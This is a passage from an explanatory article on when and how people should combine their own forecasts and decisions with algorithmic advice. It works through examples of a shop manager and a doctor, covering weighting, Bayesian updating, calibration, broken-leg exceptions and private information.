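Each strategy puts a particular weight on the advice. The most accurate strategy is the one whose weight is closest to the best weight, 1/(1 + m), because error grows with the squared distance from it. With a p of 1, weighting is always at least as accurate as the other strategies. Averaging is most accurate when the two sources are similarly accurate, or when the judge misjudges the difference so badly that a weight of one half is closer to the best weight than the judge's own estimate is. Choosing beats weighting only when one source is far more accurate and the judge knows which one it is but greatly underestimates how much more accurate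 it is.

Suppose a judge overrates their own relative accuracy threefold, so that p is 3. Because the model works with variances, this means misjudging the ratio of typical errors by a factor of about 1.7. According to the formulas, choosing is best if the algorithm's typical error is less than 58% of the judge's, because the judge still recognises the algorithm as the better source, and adopting its answer outright makes up for underrating it. Averaging is best between 58% and 147%. Above 147%, the judge really is much more accurate, and weighting is best because it gives the advice a small weight, though smaller than it deserves.

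The shop's algorithm, at 60%, falls just inside the range where averaging is best. A manager with a p of 3 believes the variance ratio is 1.08 when it is 0.36, and so feels slightly more accurate than the algorithm. If this manager weights by perceived accuracy, the algorithm gets 0.48 and the squared error is 35.3, barely above the 34.0 of the plain average. If the manager instead chooses the estimate that seems more accurate, the algorithm gets no weight and the same mistaken belief leads to a squared error of 100.

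Weighting works even when the manager misjudges relative accuracy by a fairly large amount. It beats the plain average unless the manager overrates their own relative accuracy by a factor of more than 2.8 or underrates it by a factor of about 12. Bednarik and Schultze also tested a mixed strategy, in which the judge averages the two estimates unless one source seems to have less than a third of the other's error variance, and then uses that source alone. Weighting was better over a wide range, mainly because judges using the mixed strategy chose one source in cases where averaging would have beaten weighting. These judges knew which source was more accurate but greatly overestimated how much more accurate it was.

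A judge can overrate their relative accuracy threefold (p = 3) without being vain. With ten past cases, sampling noise alone produces an overestimate at least that large about one time in twenty, even if the judge calculates everything correctly.

However, a judge cannot pick a strategy from the regions, because a manager who knew that p was 3 would divide the perceived ratio by 3 and weight correctly. The regions are more useful for seeing how much an unnoticed error harms each strategy. Such an error makes choosing the riskiest strategy, while weighting is safe when the difference in accuracy is at least moderate.

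### Doubt about the algorithm

So far the algorithm has had one true accuracy, which the judge has estimated well or badly. A judge may also know that the algorithm has some chance of a serious fault. Suppose the manager's own error variance is known to be 100 and the errors are independent. The algorithm's error variance is 36 when it works normally, but there is a 0.1 probability that a fault in its data has raised the variance to 400, a typical error of 20 coats.

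If the manager has to fix a weight in advance, the best choice depends only on the expected variance of the algorithm's error. That is 0.9 × 36 + 0.1 × 400 = 72.4, so the best weight is 100/172.4, or 0.58, which gives an expected squared error of 42. A manager who relies on the most likely accuracy will keep using 0.74, which raises the error to 46. The plain average gives 43, almost as good as the best fixed weight. Always adopting the algorithm's answer gives 72.4, which is better than ignoring it but much worse than any of the three mixtures.

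The manager can improve on a fixed weight by looking at how far apart the two forecasts are. They will differ by more than 40 coats in about 0.06% of months if the algorithm works, and in about 7% of months if it has the fault. A very large gap is therefore evidence of a fault, provided the manager has no other information about sales. The best weight is 0.74 if the algorithm works and 0.20 if it has the fault, so the manager should average the two, weighting each by the probability of that case given the gap.

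| Gap between the forecasts | Probability of a fault | Best weight on the algorithm | Move towards the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 coats | 7% | 0.70 | 7.0 coats |
| 20 coats | 14% | 0.66 | 13.2 coats |
| 30 coats | 39% | 0.53 | 15.8 coats |
| 40 coats | 81% | 0.30 | 12.1 coats |
| 50 coats | 98% | 0.21 | 10.6 coats |

At a gap of 40 coats, the algorithm should get less than a third of the weight, even though it is more accurate than the manager on average. The rule that a more accurate algorithm should get more than half applies only when the judge knows both accuracies and has learned nothing more from the case at hand.

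A track record can settle this kind of doubt quickly. If the algorithm has been off by about 6 coats in each of ten cases, the probability that it has had the fault all along falls from one in ten to less than one in ten thousand. Ten cases are enough to rule out an algorithm that has never worked, though too few to determine the best weight precisely. They are less reassuring if the fault can appear suddenly in any month.

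### Discounting distant advice

People often give less weight to advice that is far from their own opinion. In two of Yaniv's 2004 experiments, judges gave near advice the most weight and far advice the least. In *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments* (Yaniv and Milyavsky, 2007), participants saw two, four or eight opinions at once and heavily discounted those furthest from their own. They still gained a lot from the advice, but less than they could have.

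Ravazzolo and Røisland (2010), in *Why do people give less weight to advice*, show that giving less weight to distant advice can be rational, though it looks stubborn, when the judge is unsure how competent the advisor is. In the table above, for example, the manager has nothing against algorithms and still moves only 30% of the way towards distant advice. Long experience may also teach people to be careful. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* observes that participants in advice experiments would earn more by taking more advice, but that outside the experiments being too trusting can end very badly. That is a better reason to distrust an unknown advisor than to distrust an algorithm with a published record of accuracy.

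The rational explanation only partly fits how people behave. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports six experiments that treated distance as a continuous scale, where earlier studies had used a few broad categories. People gave little weight to distant advice, but they also gave little to very near advice, mainly because they often kept their first answer when the advice was close to it. In the manager's table, the nearest advice deserves the most weight, but ignoring it makes little difference. If the algorithm's forecast is 2 coats away, the manager who ignores it misses an adjustment of only about one and a half coats.

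Schultze and colleagues also found that advice close to people's initial estimates made them more confident in their final answers, even when they kept those estimates unchanged. This is reasonable because close agreement makes a fault less likely. In the manager's case, it lowers the probability from 10% to between 5% and 6%.

The size of people's adjustments fits less well. In these experiments, people moved further in absolute terms the more distant the advice was. But the manager should move almost 16 coats at a gap of 30 and only about 11 at a gap of 50, because a fault is nearly certain at the larger gap. This suggests that participants responded more to the distance itself than to what it implied about the advisor. It does not prove that they were wrong, since other assumptions about the fault would produce a different curve.

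### Doubt about the judge

A large gap between a judge's estimate and the advice shows that at least one of them is probably wrong, but not which one. Ravazzolo and Røisland's result assumes that judges know their own competence better than the advisor's. If judges are less sure of their own competence than of the advisor's, the conclusion reverses.

Suppose the algorithm's error variance is known to be 36, while the manager's typical error is 10 coats with probability 0.9 and 30 coats with probability 0.1. The larger error may occur because the manager is new to the job or is misreading a change in the market. The best fixed weight on the algorithm rises from 0.74 to 0.83. Once the manager sees the algorithm's estimate, its weight should be 0.75 if it is 10 coats from the manager's own estimate and 0.93 if it is 40 coats away. Distant advice now deserves more weight because the distance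 is most likely due to the manager's own mistake.

When both sources are in doubt, the two doubts largely cancel. If the algorithm may have its fault and the manager may independently be having a bad spell, the best weight falls only from 0.71 at a gap of 10 coats to 0.67 at a gap of 40. If the doubts about the two sources were exactly alike, the best weight would be one half at any gap.

Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, address the same difficulty for groups of forecasters. Their method gives less weight to a forecast far from the rest of the group, but it also considers each forecaster's past accuracy, because an outlier may have information the others lack. The method outperformed the leading alternatives on Walmart sales and American economic indicators, and did consistently well when it gave balanced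 influence to current disagreement and past accuracy. A manager with one algorithm has only two forecasts to compare, their own and the algorithm's. Both are equally far from their midpoint, so the manager needs other evidence to decide which is more likely to be wrong.

That evidence has to include an honest view of the manager's own record. A manager who doubts only the algorithm will blame it for every large disagreement, and people who use AI often overestimate their own performance. In the case where both accuracies are in doubt, such a manager would give the algorithm a weight of 0.30 at a gap of 40 coats, when the best weight is 0.67.

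## How should advice be combined in yes-or-no decisions and probabilities?

A shop manager can choose a number between two forecasts, but a yes-or-no decision has no middle option. If a doctor thinks a patient has no infection and an algorithm classifies the patient as infected, the doctor must either prescribe an antibiotic or not. Combining a right answer with a wrong one can't produce anything better than the right one, so categories need a different rule from quantities. The best rule depends on how much the judge knows about the evidence behind each answer.

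### Two bare votes

In the simplest case, the judge has only two votes to go on, a yes or no from the doctor and a yes or no from the algorithm, and a wrong yes is as bad as a wrong no. All disagreements are alike because the doctor is equally sure in every case, the algorithm gives no score, and it doesn't matter which of them answered yes.

The doctor should then side with the more accurate source at every disagreement. To see why, let a be the share of cases in which both are right, b the share in which only the algorithm is right, and c the share in which only the doctor is right. The algorithm's accuracy is a + b and the doctor's is a + c. If the doctor adopts the algorithm's answer in a share w of their disagreements (the reliance level), the final decision is right in this share of cases:

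a + wb + (1 − w)c = (a + c) + w(b − c)

The difference b − c is the algorithm's accuracy minus the doctor's. If the algorithm is more accurate, every increase in w helps, so the best reliance level is 1, and if the doctor is more accurate, it is 0. The error correlation affects how often the two disagree, but not b − c. The table shows this for 100 cases, of which the algorithm gets 80 right and the doctor 70.

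| Error correlation | Both right | Only the algorithm right | Only the doctor right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.33 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| 0 | 56 | 24 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.55 | 66 | 14 | 4 | 16 |

In every row, always following the algorithm gives 80 right decisions, never following it gives 70, and following it half the time gives 75. The correlation affects only how much a doctor could gain by telling good advice from bad. A doctor who always knew when to follow the algorithm would make 100 right decisions in the first row but only 84 in the last.

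If the doctor and the algorithm make independent errors, an answer they agree on is right 90% of the time, while the algorithm's answer is right only 63% of the time when they disagree. The doctor's vote should therefore affect how confident anyone is in the algorithm's answer, but it never changes the decision. When the task is to estimate a quantity, by contrast, a judge with independent errors always deserves some weight.

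The doctor does need to know which source is more accurate, and a short record can mislead. If their errors are independent, this doctor will appear more accurate than the algorithm after ten cases about one time in five, and the two will be tied almost as often.

Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, restate a rule that Nitzan and Paroush published in 1982 for independent votes when yes and no are equally likely beforehand. Each voter gets a weight equal to the logarithm of the odds of being right, ln(p / (1 − p)), and the side with more total weight wins. Suppose an algorithm is right 80% of the time and each of two doctors is right 70% of the time. The algorithm's weight is then 1.39 and each doctor's is 0.85. With only two voters, the one with more weight always wins, so the pair is right exactly as often as its better member, as *Online Mixture of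 Experts* (2025) shows. With three, the doctors can overrule the algorithm when they agree, because their combined weight is 1.69. If the second doctor settles disagreements between the algorithm and the first doctor, the final decision is right in 82.6% of cases.

That advantage disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. At 90% accuracy, its weight is 2.20, more than the two doctors' combined weight, and using the second doctor as a tiebreaker gives an accuracy of 86.8%, lower than the algorithm's own. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) similarly finds that people who accept most advice from a more accurate AI system can outperform a procedure with a human tiebreaker, even if they are poor at spotting the AI's mistakes.

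*Beyond AI advice* also distinguishes how often people follow correct advice from how often they follow wrong advice. In the table's middle row, only the algorithm is right in 24 disagreements and only the doctor is right in 14. The doctor therefore does better than the algorithm only by rejecting wrong advice at more than 24/14, or about 1.7, times the rate of rejecting correct advice. A doctor who rejects 40% of the wrong advice and 20% of the correct advice makes 80.8 right decisions out of 100, slightly more than the algorithm.

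### Adding the strength of the evidence

Real disagreements usually come with more information than two votes. The condition may be rare, or one of the signals may be much stronger than the other. Bayes' rule combines such information most easily in terms of odds. A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, and a probability of 50% to odds of 1 to 1. The strength of a signal is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the signal is among people who have the condition than among people who do not. The rule is

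odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each independent piece of evidence adds to or subtracts from the log-odds.

Suppose 10% of patients have an infection. An algorithm raises an alarm for 90% of infected patients and 10% of the others, so its alarm has a likelihood ratio of 9. The alarm raises the odds of infection from 1:9 to 1:1, a probability of 50%. The doctor suspects an infection in 80% of infected patients and 20% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 4. If the doctor's signal is independent of the algorithm's and the doctor also suspects an infection, the odds rise to 4:1, a probability of 80%. If the doctor instead does not suspect one, the likelihood ratio is 20/80, or one quarter, and the probability falls to 20%. In natural logarithms of the odds, the first calculation is −2.20 + 2.20 +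 1.39 = 1.39, and the second ends at −1.39.

Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 patients, 100 are infected, and the algorithm raises an alarm for 90 of them and for 90 healthy patients. Among these 180 patients, the doctor also suspects an infection in 72 of the infected and 18 of the healthy, so 80% of the patients flagged by both are infected. Of the 90 flagged only by the algorithm, 18 are infected, or 20%.

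The algorithm here is right for 90% of patients and the doctor for 80%, but the doctor should not always follow the algorithm. Infections are rare, so an alarm from only one of them is usually false, even when it comes from the algorithm. This is consistent with the result for bare votes, because it now matters which of the two raised the alarm. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best rule is to treat only patients for whom both raise an alarm. That gives the right decision for 95.4% of patients, compared with 90% for the algorithm alone.

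Averaging the two probabilities would also give the wrong answer. The probability is 50% given only the algorithm's alarm and 31% given only the doctor's suspicion, so the average is about 40%, half the correct figure of 80%. Each probability already includes the low base rate, so averaging counts it twice and ignores that two independent signals point the same way. The correct calculation for independent signals is to multiply the two odds and divide by the odds of the base rate.

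This also makes the weight of advice a poor measure for probabilities. A rational doctor who raises an estimate from 31% to 80% after learning that an algorithm estimated 50% has a weight of advice of 2.6.

### What the algorithm adds to what the judge already knows

The 80% figure assumes that the two signals are conditionally independent. This means that among infected patients, the doctor is equally likely to suspect an infection whether or not the algorithm raises an alarm, and the same is true among healthy patients. The assumption is often false because the doctor and the algorithm may look at the same X-ray.

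In the extreme case, the doctor's opinion only repeats what the algorithm detected. Suppose the doctor reaches the same conclusion as the algorithm for seven out of eight patients, whether or not they are infected. The doctor still suspects an infection in 80% of infected patients and 20% of uninfected ones, as before. But among patients the algorithm has flagged, the doctor suspects an infection equally often in the infected and the uninfected. The doctor's suspicion therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability of infection stays at 50%. Separate accuracy records for the doctor and the algorithm are not enough to determine whether the right answer is 50% or 80%.

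The correct update therefore uses only what the algorithm adds to what the judge already knows. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, write it in log-odds form:

log-odds given both = log-odds given the judge's own signal + log of the algorithm's likelihood ratio among cases with that same signal

People who ignore the last condition treat the algorithm's output as new evidence. This can shift their belief too far, as when the doctor who only repeats the algorithm moves to an estimate of 80%.

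Treating the algorithm's advice as independent when it isn't can also push the belief the wrong way. Suppose the doctor has noticed a shadow on an X-ray and puts the probability of infection at 50%, while the algorithm puts it at 30%. Compared with the base rate of 10%, the algorithm's figure is evidence for an infection, with a likelihood ratio of 3.9, and a doctor who treats it as independent will go up to 79%. But if the algorithm has already taken account of everything the doctor saw, and its probabilities are accurate, its 30% means that this shadow is less worrying than most, and the doctor should go down to 30%.

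Agarwal and colleagues, who estimate these terms in an experiment with radiologists, show that ignoring the overlap can make a judge's decisions worse than they would be without advice. Giving the algorithm too little weight does not have this effect, because a judge who updates in the right direction but not far enough changes a decision only when an ideal reasoner would change it too.

Errors can also be correlated across AI systems. For *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. Errors from different families of openly available models had an average correlation of about 0.6 on the underlying scale that Li and Hai estimate. Repeated answers from the same model had a median correlation of 1.00, and taking the majority of three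 such answers barely reduced losses. Three identical answers from one model should therefore count as roughly one. Li and Hai also show that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than a split vote if the models' errors are more strongly correlated in bad cases than in good ones.

If two advisers' errors are negatively correlated, their agreement is stronger evidence than it would be if the errors were independent. Byun and Wilder apply this to an investor who combines an expert's opinion with an AI system's but doesn't know exactly how the two are related. Their rule overrides the expert only when doing so would help under every relationship the investor considers possible. With negatively correlated errors, this rule never does worse in expectation than the expert alone. They find positive correlations between people's and language models' errors, which limit how often this guarantee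 will apply.

### When one kind of mistake costs more

So far, both mistakes have cost the same, which makes 50% the natural dividing line. If missing an infection is worse than giving an unnecessary antibiotic, the doctor should treat at a lower probability. Treating is better when

probability of infection > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The threshold is 10% if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and about 3% if it is 30 times as bad. The next table applies these thresholds to the earlier example with independent signals.

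| Algorithm | Doctor | Probability of infection | Equal costs | Miss 9 times as costly | Miss 30 times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| alarm | alarm | 80% | treat | treat | treat |
| alarm | no alarm | 20% | do not treat | treat | treat |
| no alarm | alarm | 5% | do not treat | do not treat | treat |
| no alarm | no alarm | 0.3% | do not treat | do not treat | do not treat |

The probabilities don't depend on how bad each error is, but the right decision does. If a missed case is as bad as an unnecessary treatment, the doctor should treat only when both alarms sound. If it is nine times as bad, the doctor should follow the algorithm, and if it is 30 times as bad, either alarm is enough. A doctor who overrides the algorithm's alarm may therefore have the right belief about it but regard unnecessary treatment as a serious harm. We can't call the override a mistake without knowing how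 bad each error is.

Keeping the probability of a condition separate from the harm of each possible error also prevents double counting. A doctor who fears missing an infection might report a probability of 40% instead of 20%. If a colleague then applies a low threshold to that figure, the same fear affects the decision twice. The same can happen with an algorithm set to raise an alarm at the slightest sign of infection. Such alarms are also common among healthy patients, so their likelihood ratio is low, and the doctor should treat them as weak evidence even if the algorithm is excellent.

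In Li and Hai's committees, accounting for costs reduced the loss more than accounting for correlated errors. They compared majority voting with a rule that sets the number of approvals required according to the costs. The rule reduced the loss from 60.3 to 52.5 on their scale when errors were treated as independent, and to 50.8 when correlations were included. Including correlations still changed the number of approvals required in 41% of cases, so the small average improvement came from many altered decisions.

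### Why a calibrated confidence score may not show when to override

Many algorithms give a probability along with their answer, and designers usually try to make it well calibrated. But even if a doctor is also well calibrated, following whichever of the two is more confident can fail badly. The next example shows this with 160 patients, for whom the doctor and the algorithm each use only two probabilities, 40% and 80%.

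| Doctor's probability | Algorithm's probability | Patients | Infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80 | 80 |
| 80% | 40% | 20 | 0 |
| 40% | 80% | 20 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 40 | 24 |

Both sources are perfectly calibrated. Each gives 100 patients an 80% probability of infection, and 80 of them are infected. Each gives the other 60 patients a 40% probability, and 24 of them are infected. If both kinds of error are equally bad, either source alone would lead to the right decision for 72.5% of patients. When their figures differ, 80% is the more confident figure, so following it means treating 40 patients who are all healthy. Accuracy falls to 60%, lower than with either source alone, and averaging the two probabilities gives the same result. Someone who had seen the whole table would treat only the patients in the first and last rows and be right for 90%.

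Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that any fixed rule for turning calibrated probabilities into a yes or a no can, in some situations, do worse than the least accurate source, unless it essentially always defers to the same source. This happens because a probability that is right on average may be wrong once the other source's probability is known. A calibrated probability of exactly 0 or 1 is the exception, since no other opinion can change it. One safe arrangement is therefore to put one party in charge and let the other correct only errors it is certain about.

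The theorem describes the worst case but doesn't show how often it occurs. It also assumes that nobody knows how the two sets of predictions are related. Peng and colleagues note that successful methods of combining predictions either rely on independence or learn that relationship from past cases. Human and algorithmic predictions are rarely independent, so a useful record must include both predictions and the outcome for each case.

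The table also illustrates a problem that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez identified in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023). Among patients to whom the doctor gives 40%, the infection rate is 60% when the algorithm's score is 40%, but zero when its score is 80%. To make the best decisions, the doctor would have to treat these patients when the score is 40% and not when it is 80%. A sensible doctor will instead become more willing to treat as the score rises. With that restriction, the best rule is to treat only when both figures are 80%, which is right for 85% of patients, compared with 90% without the restriction. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that there are infinitely many situations in which a calibrated score has this effect.

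They call a score aligned with the judge if the outcome never becomes less likely as the score, the judge's own confidence, or both increase. With perfect alignment, a judge who always treats a higher score as stronger evidence can make the best decisions. Multicalibration, which here means calibrating the score separately for each level of the judge's confidence, is enough to achieve this. In the example, when the doctor's own figure is 40%, the algorithm would display 60% instead of its original 40%, and 0% instead of 80%. When the doctor's figure is 80%, it would replace those same scores with 0% and 100%, respectively. The doctor could then treat whenever the display exceeded 50% and be right for 90% of patients. This requires the doctor to state a probability first, and the algorithm's designers to have enough past cases at each level of confidence. The displayed figure already includes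 the doctor's opinion, so the doctor should not add it again.

Limited evidence suggests that alignment helps real people. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed 15,063 answers that 471 people gave on four tasks with AI advice. People's confidence rose with the AI's score whether or not the pattern of outcomes justified it. Alignment was nearly perfect in only one task, recognising cities from photographs. This was also the only task in which people with advice separated the two kinds of case better than the AI alone. However, the tasks differed in many other ways, so alignment may not explain this result.

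Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, followed this with an experiment on 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random, first alone and then after seeing a calibrated AI's probability that it was red. The researchers controlled the alignment by biasing which cards people saw. Among people whose first guess was not the best one, those in the better-aligned groups then chose the best colour at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-aligned group. But biasing the cards also changes what people know. In a cleaner comparison, the researchers kept the cards the same and realigned only the AI's probabilities, which raised the share of best guesses by about two percentage points. This realignment was only partial, reducing the largest alignment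 violation from 0.20 to 0.12, so a better one might achieve more.

Alignment may also make it easier to learn when to trust an algorithm. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, show that with perfect alignment the best policy is to set a threshold on the algorithm's score for each level of the judge's confidence. With ten levels of score and four of confidence, a judge then has to learn four thresholds instead of the right decision for each of 40 combinations. Simulated learners that used this shortcut on data from the two earlier studies generally learned faster, even though the alignment was imperfect. They failed to find the best policy in one task, predicting people's incomes, where the outcome did not reliably become more likely as the score rose. The simulations did not test whether people learn this way.

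How confident a score looks can also affect what people learn from it. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed signs of cancer, before and after practising with a network that was right 94% of the time. One group saw the network's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate system, another saw recalibrated probabilities, and a third saw only its answers. When the novices later worked without the network, only the first group's calibration had improved, and its calibration error was about a third lower. The well-calibrated scores were mostly close to 0 or 1, which gave people who were already overconfident little reason to become more cautious. The experiment tested judgments made without the network, so it does not show that cautious scores improve decisions while people are using it.

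## When should the weight change from case to case?

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example of when to override a formula in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A sociologist's equation gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken a leg. It would be unreasonable to rely on the equation tonight, even if it is excellent on most evenings.

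Psychologists now call any such exception a broken-leg case. The doctor in the story has private information, meaning facts that the judge has and the algorithm does not use. A patient's medication is private information in this sense if the risk score leaves it out, even if it is in the hospital's records.

Meehl thought people should override formulas sparingly. In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned that clinicians who are allowed to override a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. A broken leg is an unusually clear exception because anyone can verify it and it almost settles the outcome, whereas neither is true of a clinician's feeling that a patient is different.

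### What it is worth to recognise the exceptions

Suppose a shop manager's sales forecasts have a typical error of 10 coats, independent of the algorithm's errors. In nine months out of ten, the algorithm's error variance is 36. In the other month, an event that the algorithm has no data on, such as a rival shop closing or roadworks outside the door, moves sales up or down by 20 coats. Missing this shift adds 20² = 400 to the algorithm's error variance, raising it to 436. The manager knows about the event and allows for it, so the manager's typical error stays at 10 coats.

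The table gives the expected squared error of several rules.

| Rule | Ordinary months | Months with an event | All months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager alone | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Algorithm alone | 36 | 436 | 76 |
| Best fixed weight on the algorithm, 0.57 | 30 | 159 | 43 |
| Algorithm in ordinary months, manager in the others | 36 | 100 | 42 |
| Weight of 0.74 in ordinary months, 0.19 in the others | 26 | 81 | 32 |

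The fixed weight is the best a manager can do without knowing which months are exceptional. It is too low in nine months out of ten and much too high in the other, and about 70% of the avoidable error comes from that one month. A manager who recognises the exceptions can cut the error from 43 to 32. Although switching between forecasts at random is a poor strategy, this manager would do slightly better than the best fixed weight even by simply adopting one forecast or the other each month.

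The harm from imagined broken legs can also be calculated. If a manager either adopts the algorithm's forecast or overrides it completely, a justified override lowers the expected squared error by 336, from 436 to 100, while an unjustified one raises it by 64, from 36 to 100. Overriding therefore beats always following the algorithm as long as there are fewer than 5.25 false alarms for each real event. If events occur in one month in ten, the manager could raise a false alarm in more than half of ordinary months and still do better than by always following the algorithm. If they occur in one month in a hundred, the limit is about 5% of ordinary months.

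The size of the event also matters. If it moves sales by only 10 coats, a justified override saves 36 and an unjustified one still costs 64, so the manager needs almost two real events for every false alarm to break even. Overriding is most likely to do harm when exceptions are rare or small.

Managers who know that they raise too many false alarms should adjust less, but they needn't stop. Suppose a manager spots every 20-coat event but also wrongly suspects one in 30% of ordinary months. In 100 months, only 10 of the 37 suspected events are real. The best weight on the algorithm in the suspicious months is then 0.41, up from 0.19 with no false alarms. The expected squared error over all months is 38.5, still below the 43 of the best fixed weight.

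### Naive advice weighting

People often keep the weight the same even when they have good reason to change it. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) call this naive advice weighting in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. In their model, a person takes a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, and uses the same weight in every case, whether or not they have valuable private information.

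Suppose an algorithm makes the best possible use of past coat sales and forecasts sales of 140. The manager reads the same history less well and would forecast 130. In an ordinary month, the best final forecast is 140. A manager who always gives the algorithm a weight of 0.6 arrives at 136, which is 4 coats too low.

Now suppose that a rival shop is closing, which the manager correctly expects to add 20 coats. The manager's own forecast rises to 150, and the best final forecast is 160, the algorithm's figure plus the 20 coats it could not foresee. The same weight of 0.6 gives 144, which is too close to the algorithm's forecast. In general, the naive forecast is

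algorithm's forecast + (1 − weight) × (effect of the private information + manager's error in reading the history)

The manager should use all of the private information in the second bracket and none of the error, but a weighted average scales both by the same factor. Raising the weight on the algorithm's advice removes more of the error but also more of the private information, and lowering it keeps more of both.

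In this example, no weight between 0 and 1 can produce the right answer when the rival shop closes. A manager who moves from 150 to 160 after seeing advice of 140 has a weight of advice of −1. A researcher who resets negative weights to 0 would record the manager as having ignored the algorithm, even though the manager used its forecast in full and adjusted it for the closure, which the forecast had left out.

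Balakrishnan and colleagues tested for this bias in an online experiment. Participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. For some products, they also had useful information that the algorithm lacked. They leaned towards giving the algorithm a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. They followed it too closely when their private information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't.

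So the same person can rely on the same algorithm too much and too little within a single session. Calling such a person averse to algorithms or too trusting is misleading, because their average weight may equal the best fixed weight, as it would for a manager who used 0.57 every month. Persuading them to trust the algorithm more would improve their predictions for the ordinary products but worsen them for the exceptional ones. This is a reason to measure how much people rely on an algorithm separately from when they rely on it.

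A constant weight is sensible for someone who can't tell which cases are exceptional. People may find this hard to tell partly because they don't know what the algorithm has already taken into account. For example, a manager can't tell whether a rival shop's closure is private information without knowing whether the algorithm has data on rival shops. In their second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore tested feature transparency, which means telling people which inputs an algorithm uses, without necessarily revealing how it works. Participants became better at judging when and how to depart from the algorithm's predictions, and their error fell by 25%.

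The third experiment tested an intervention meant to stop participants from averaging and make them use only their private information when they departed from the algorithm's prediction. In the example, the manager would start at 140, ask what the algorithm had left out, and add either 20 coats or none. The intervention reduced prediction error by 34%.

Both remedies suit exceptions that come from a missing input. An algorithm can also fail on a case even when it has every input, because it saw nothing similar in training. *Warnings and Endorsements* deals with such outliers. Using a warning and an endorsement together brought participants' predictions 49% closer to optimal, and the interventions also worked for cases only slightly outside the range of the training data. Designers can recognise many of these outliers because they know what the training data covered, but they can't recognise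 an exception such as a broken leg that only the family doctor knows about.

### Asking people only for an adjustment

An organisation can also avoid the problem by changing what it asks people for. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) considers a system in which the algorithm makes the final prediction, using a person's judgement as an input. The usual approach is to ask the person for a direct forecast, such as 150 coats. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong propose asking for a private information adjustment, which is how much the algorithm should change its forecast because of information that the person has and the algorithm does not use. The manager would answer "plus 20".

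If people were perfectly consistent, the two questions would work equally well, because the system could subtract the manager's known reading of the sales history from the direct forecast and recover the 20 coats. But the manager may read the same history as 130 one day and 145 the next, so a forecast of 150 could reflect either a large private adjustment or an unusually high reading of the history. Asking for the adjustment keeps this noise out of the answer.

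A short calculation shows how much that can matter. Suppose private events typically move sales by 10 coats, a variance of 100. The manager makes random errors in reading the history and separate random errors in judging the event. A direct forecast contains both errors and an adjustment contains only the second. If the system scales the manager's answer in the best way, the squared error that the event still causes is

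100 × noise variance / (100 + noise variance)

| Typical error in reading the history | Typical error in judging the event | Error left after a direct forecast | Error left after an adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 coats | 5 coats | 20 | 20 |
| 5 coats | 5 coats | 33 | 20 |
| 10 coats | 5 coats | 56 | 20 |
| 10 coats | 20 coats | 83 | 80 |

Ignoring the manager would leave an error of 100. The adjustment is far better in the third row, where the manager handles the history erratically but judges events well. In the last row, the manager knows so little about how events affect sales that neither question helps much. Ibrahim and colleagues prove the same pattern in their own models, where the advantage of asking for an adjustment grows with the random error people make when using public data and shrinks with the random error they make when using private information. Their experiments with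 students and online workers supported these predictions.

Asking only how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast has a drawback when the manager's own reading of the public data is useful. In the ten-month example, a manager who added the correct 20 coats for the event and otherwise adopted the algorithm's forecast would have an expected squared error of 36 every month. That is worse than the 32 from switching between weights of 0.74 and 0.19, because it discards the manager's reading of the history, whose errors are independent of the algorithm's. The best procedure is to correct the algorithm's forecast for the event and then give the corrected forecast a weight of 0.74, which leaves an error of 26.5. Adjustment alone is better when the manager's reading of the history adds little beyond noise.

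Knowing what information the algorithm uses also matters. If the algorithm has already accounted for the shop closing, a manager who adds 20 coats counts the closure twice.

### Testing whether a judge has private information

A manager's belief that they know something useful is weak evidence that they do. Comparing their accuracy with the algorithm's doesn't show whether they do either, because a manager can have valuable private information and still make worse forecasts. They may use the public data badly or add random error to their judgments.

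Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, propose a more direct test. Their idea is to look for cases that are identical in all the information available to the algorithm. No algorithm could tell such cases apart, so a person who regularly can must be using something else. The test has four steps:

1. Pair up cases with identical inputs, or inputs as close to identical as possible.
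2. Calculate the total error of the person's predictions.
3. Swap the two predictions within each pair with a probability of one half, and calculate the total error again. Repeat this many times.
4. Count how often the swapped predictions do as well as the real ones. If this almost never happens, chance is a poor explanation for the person's success.

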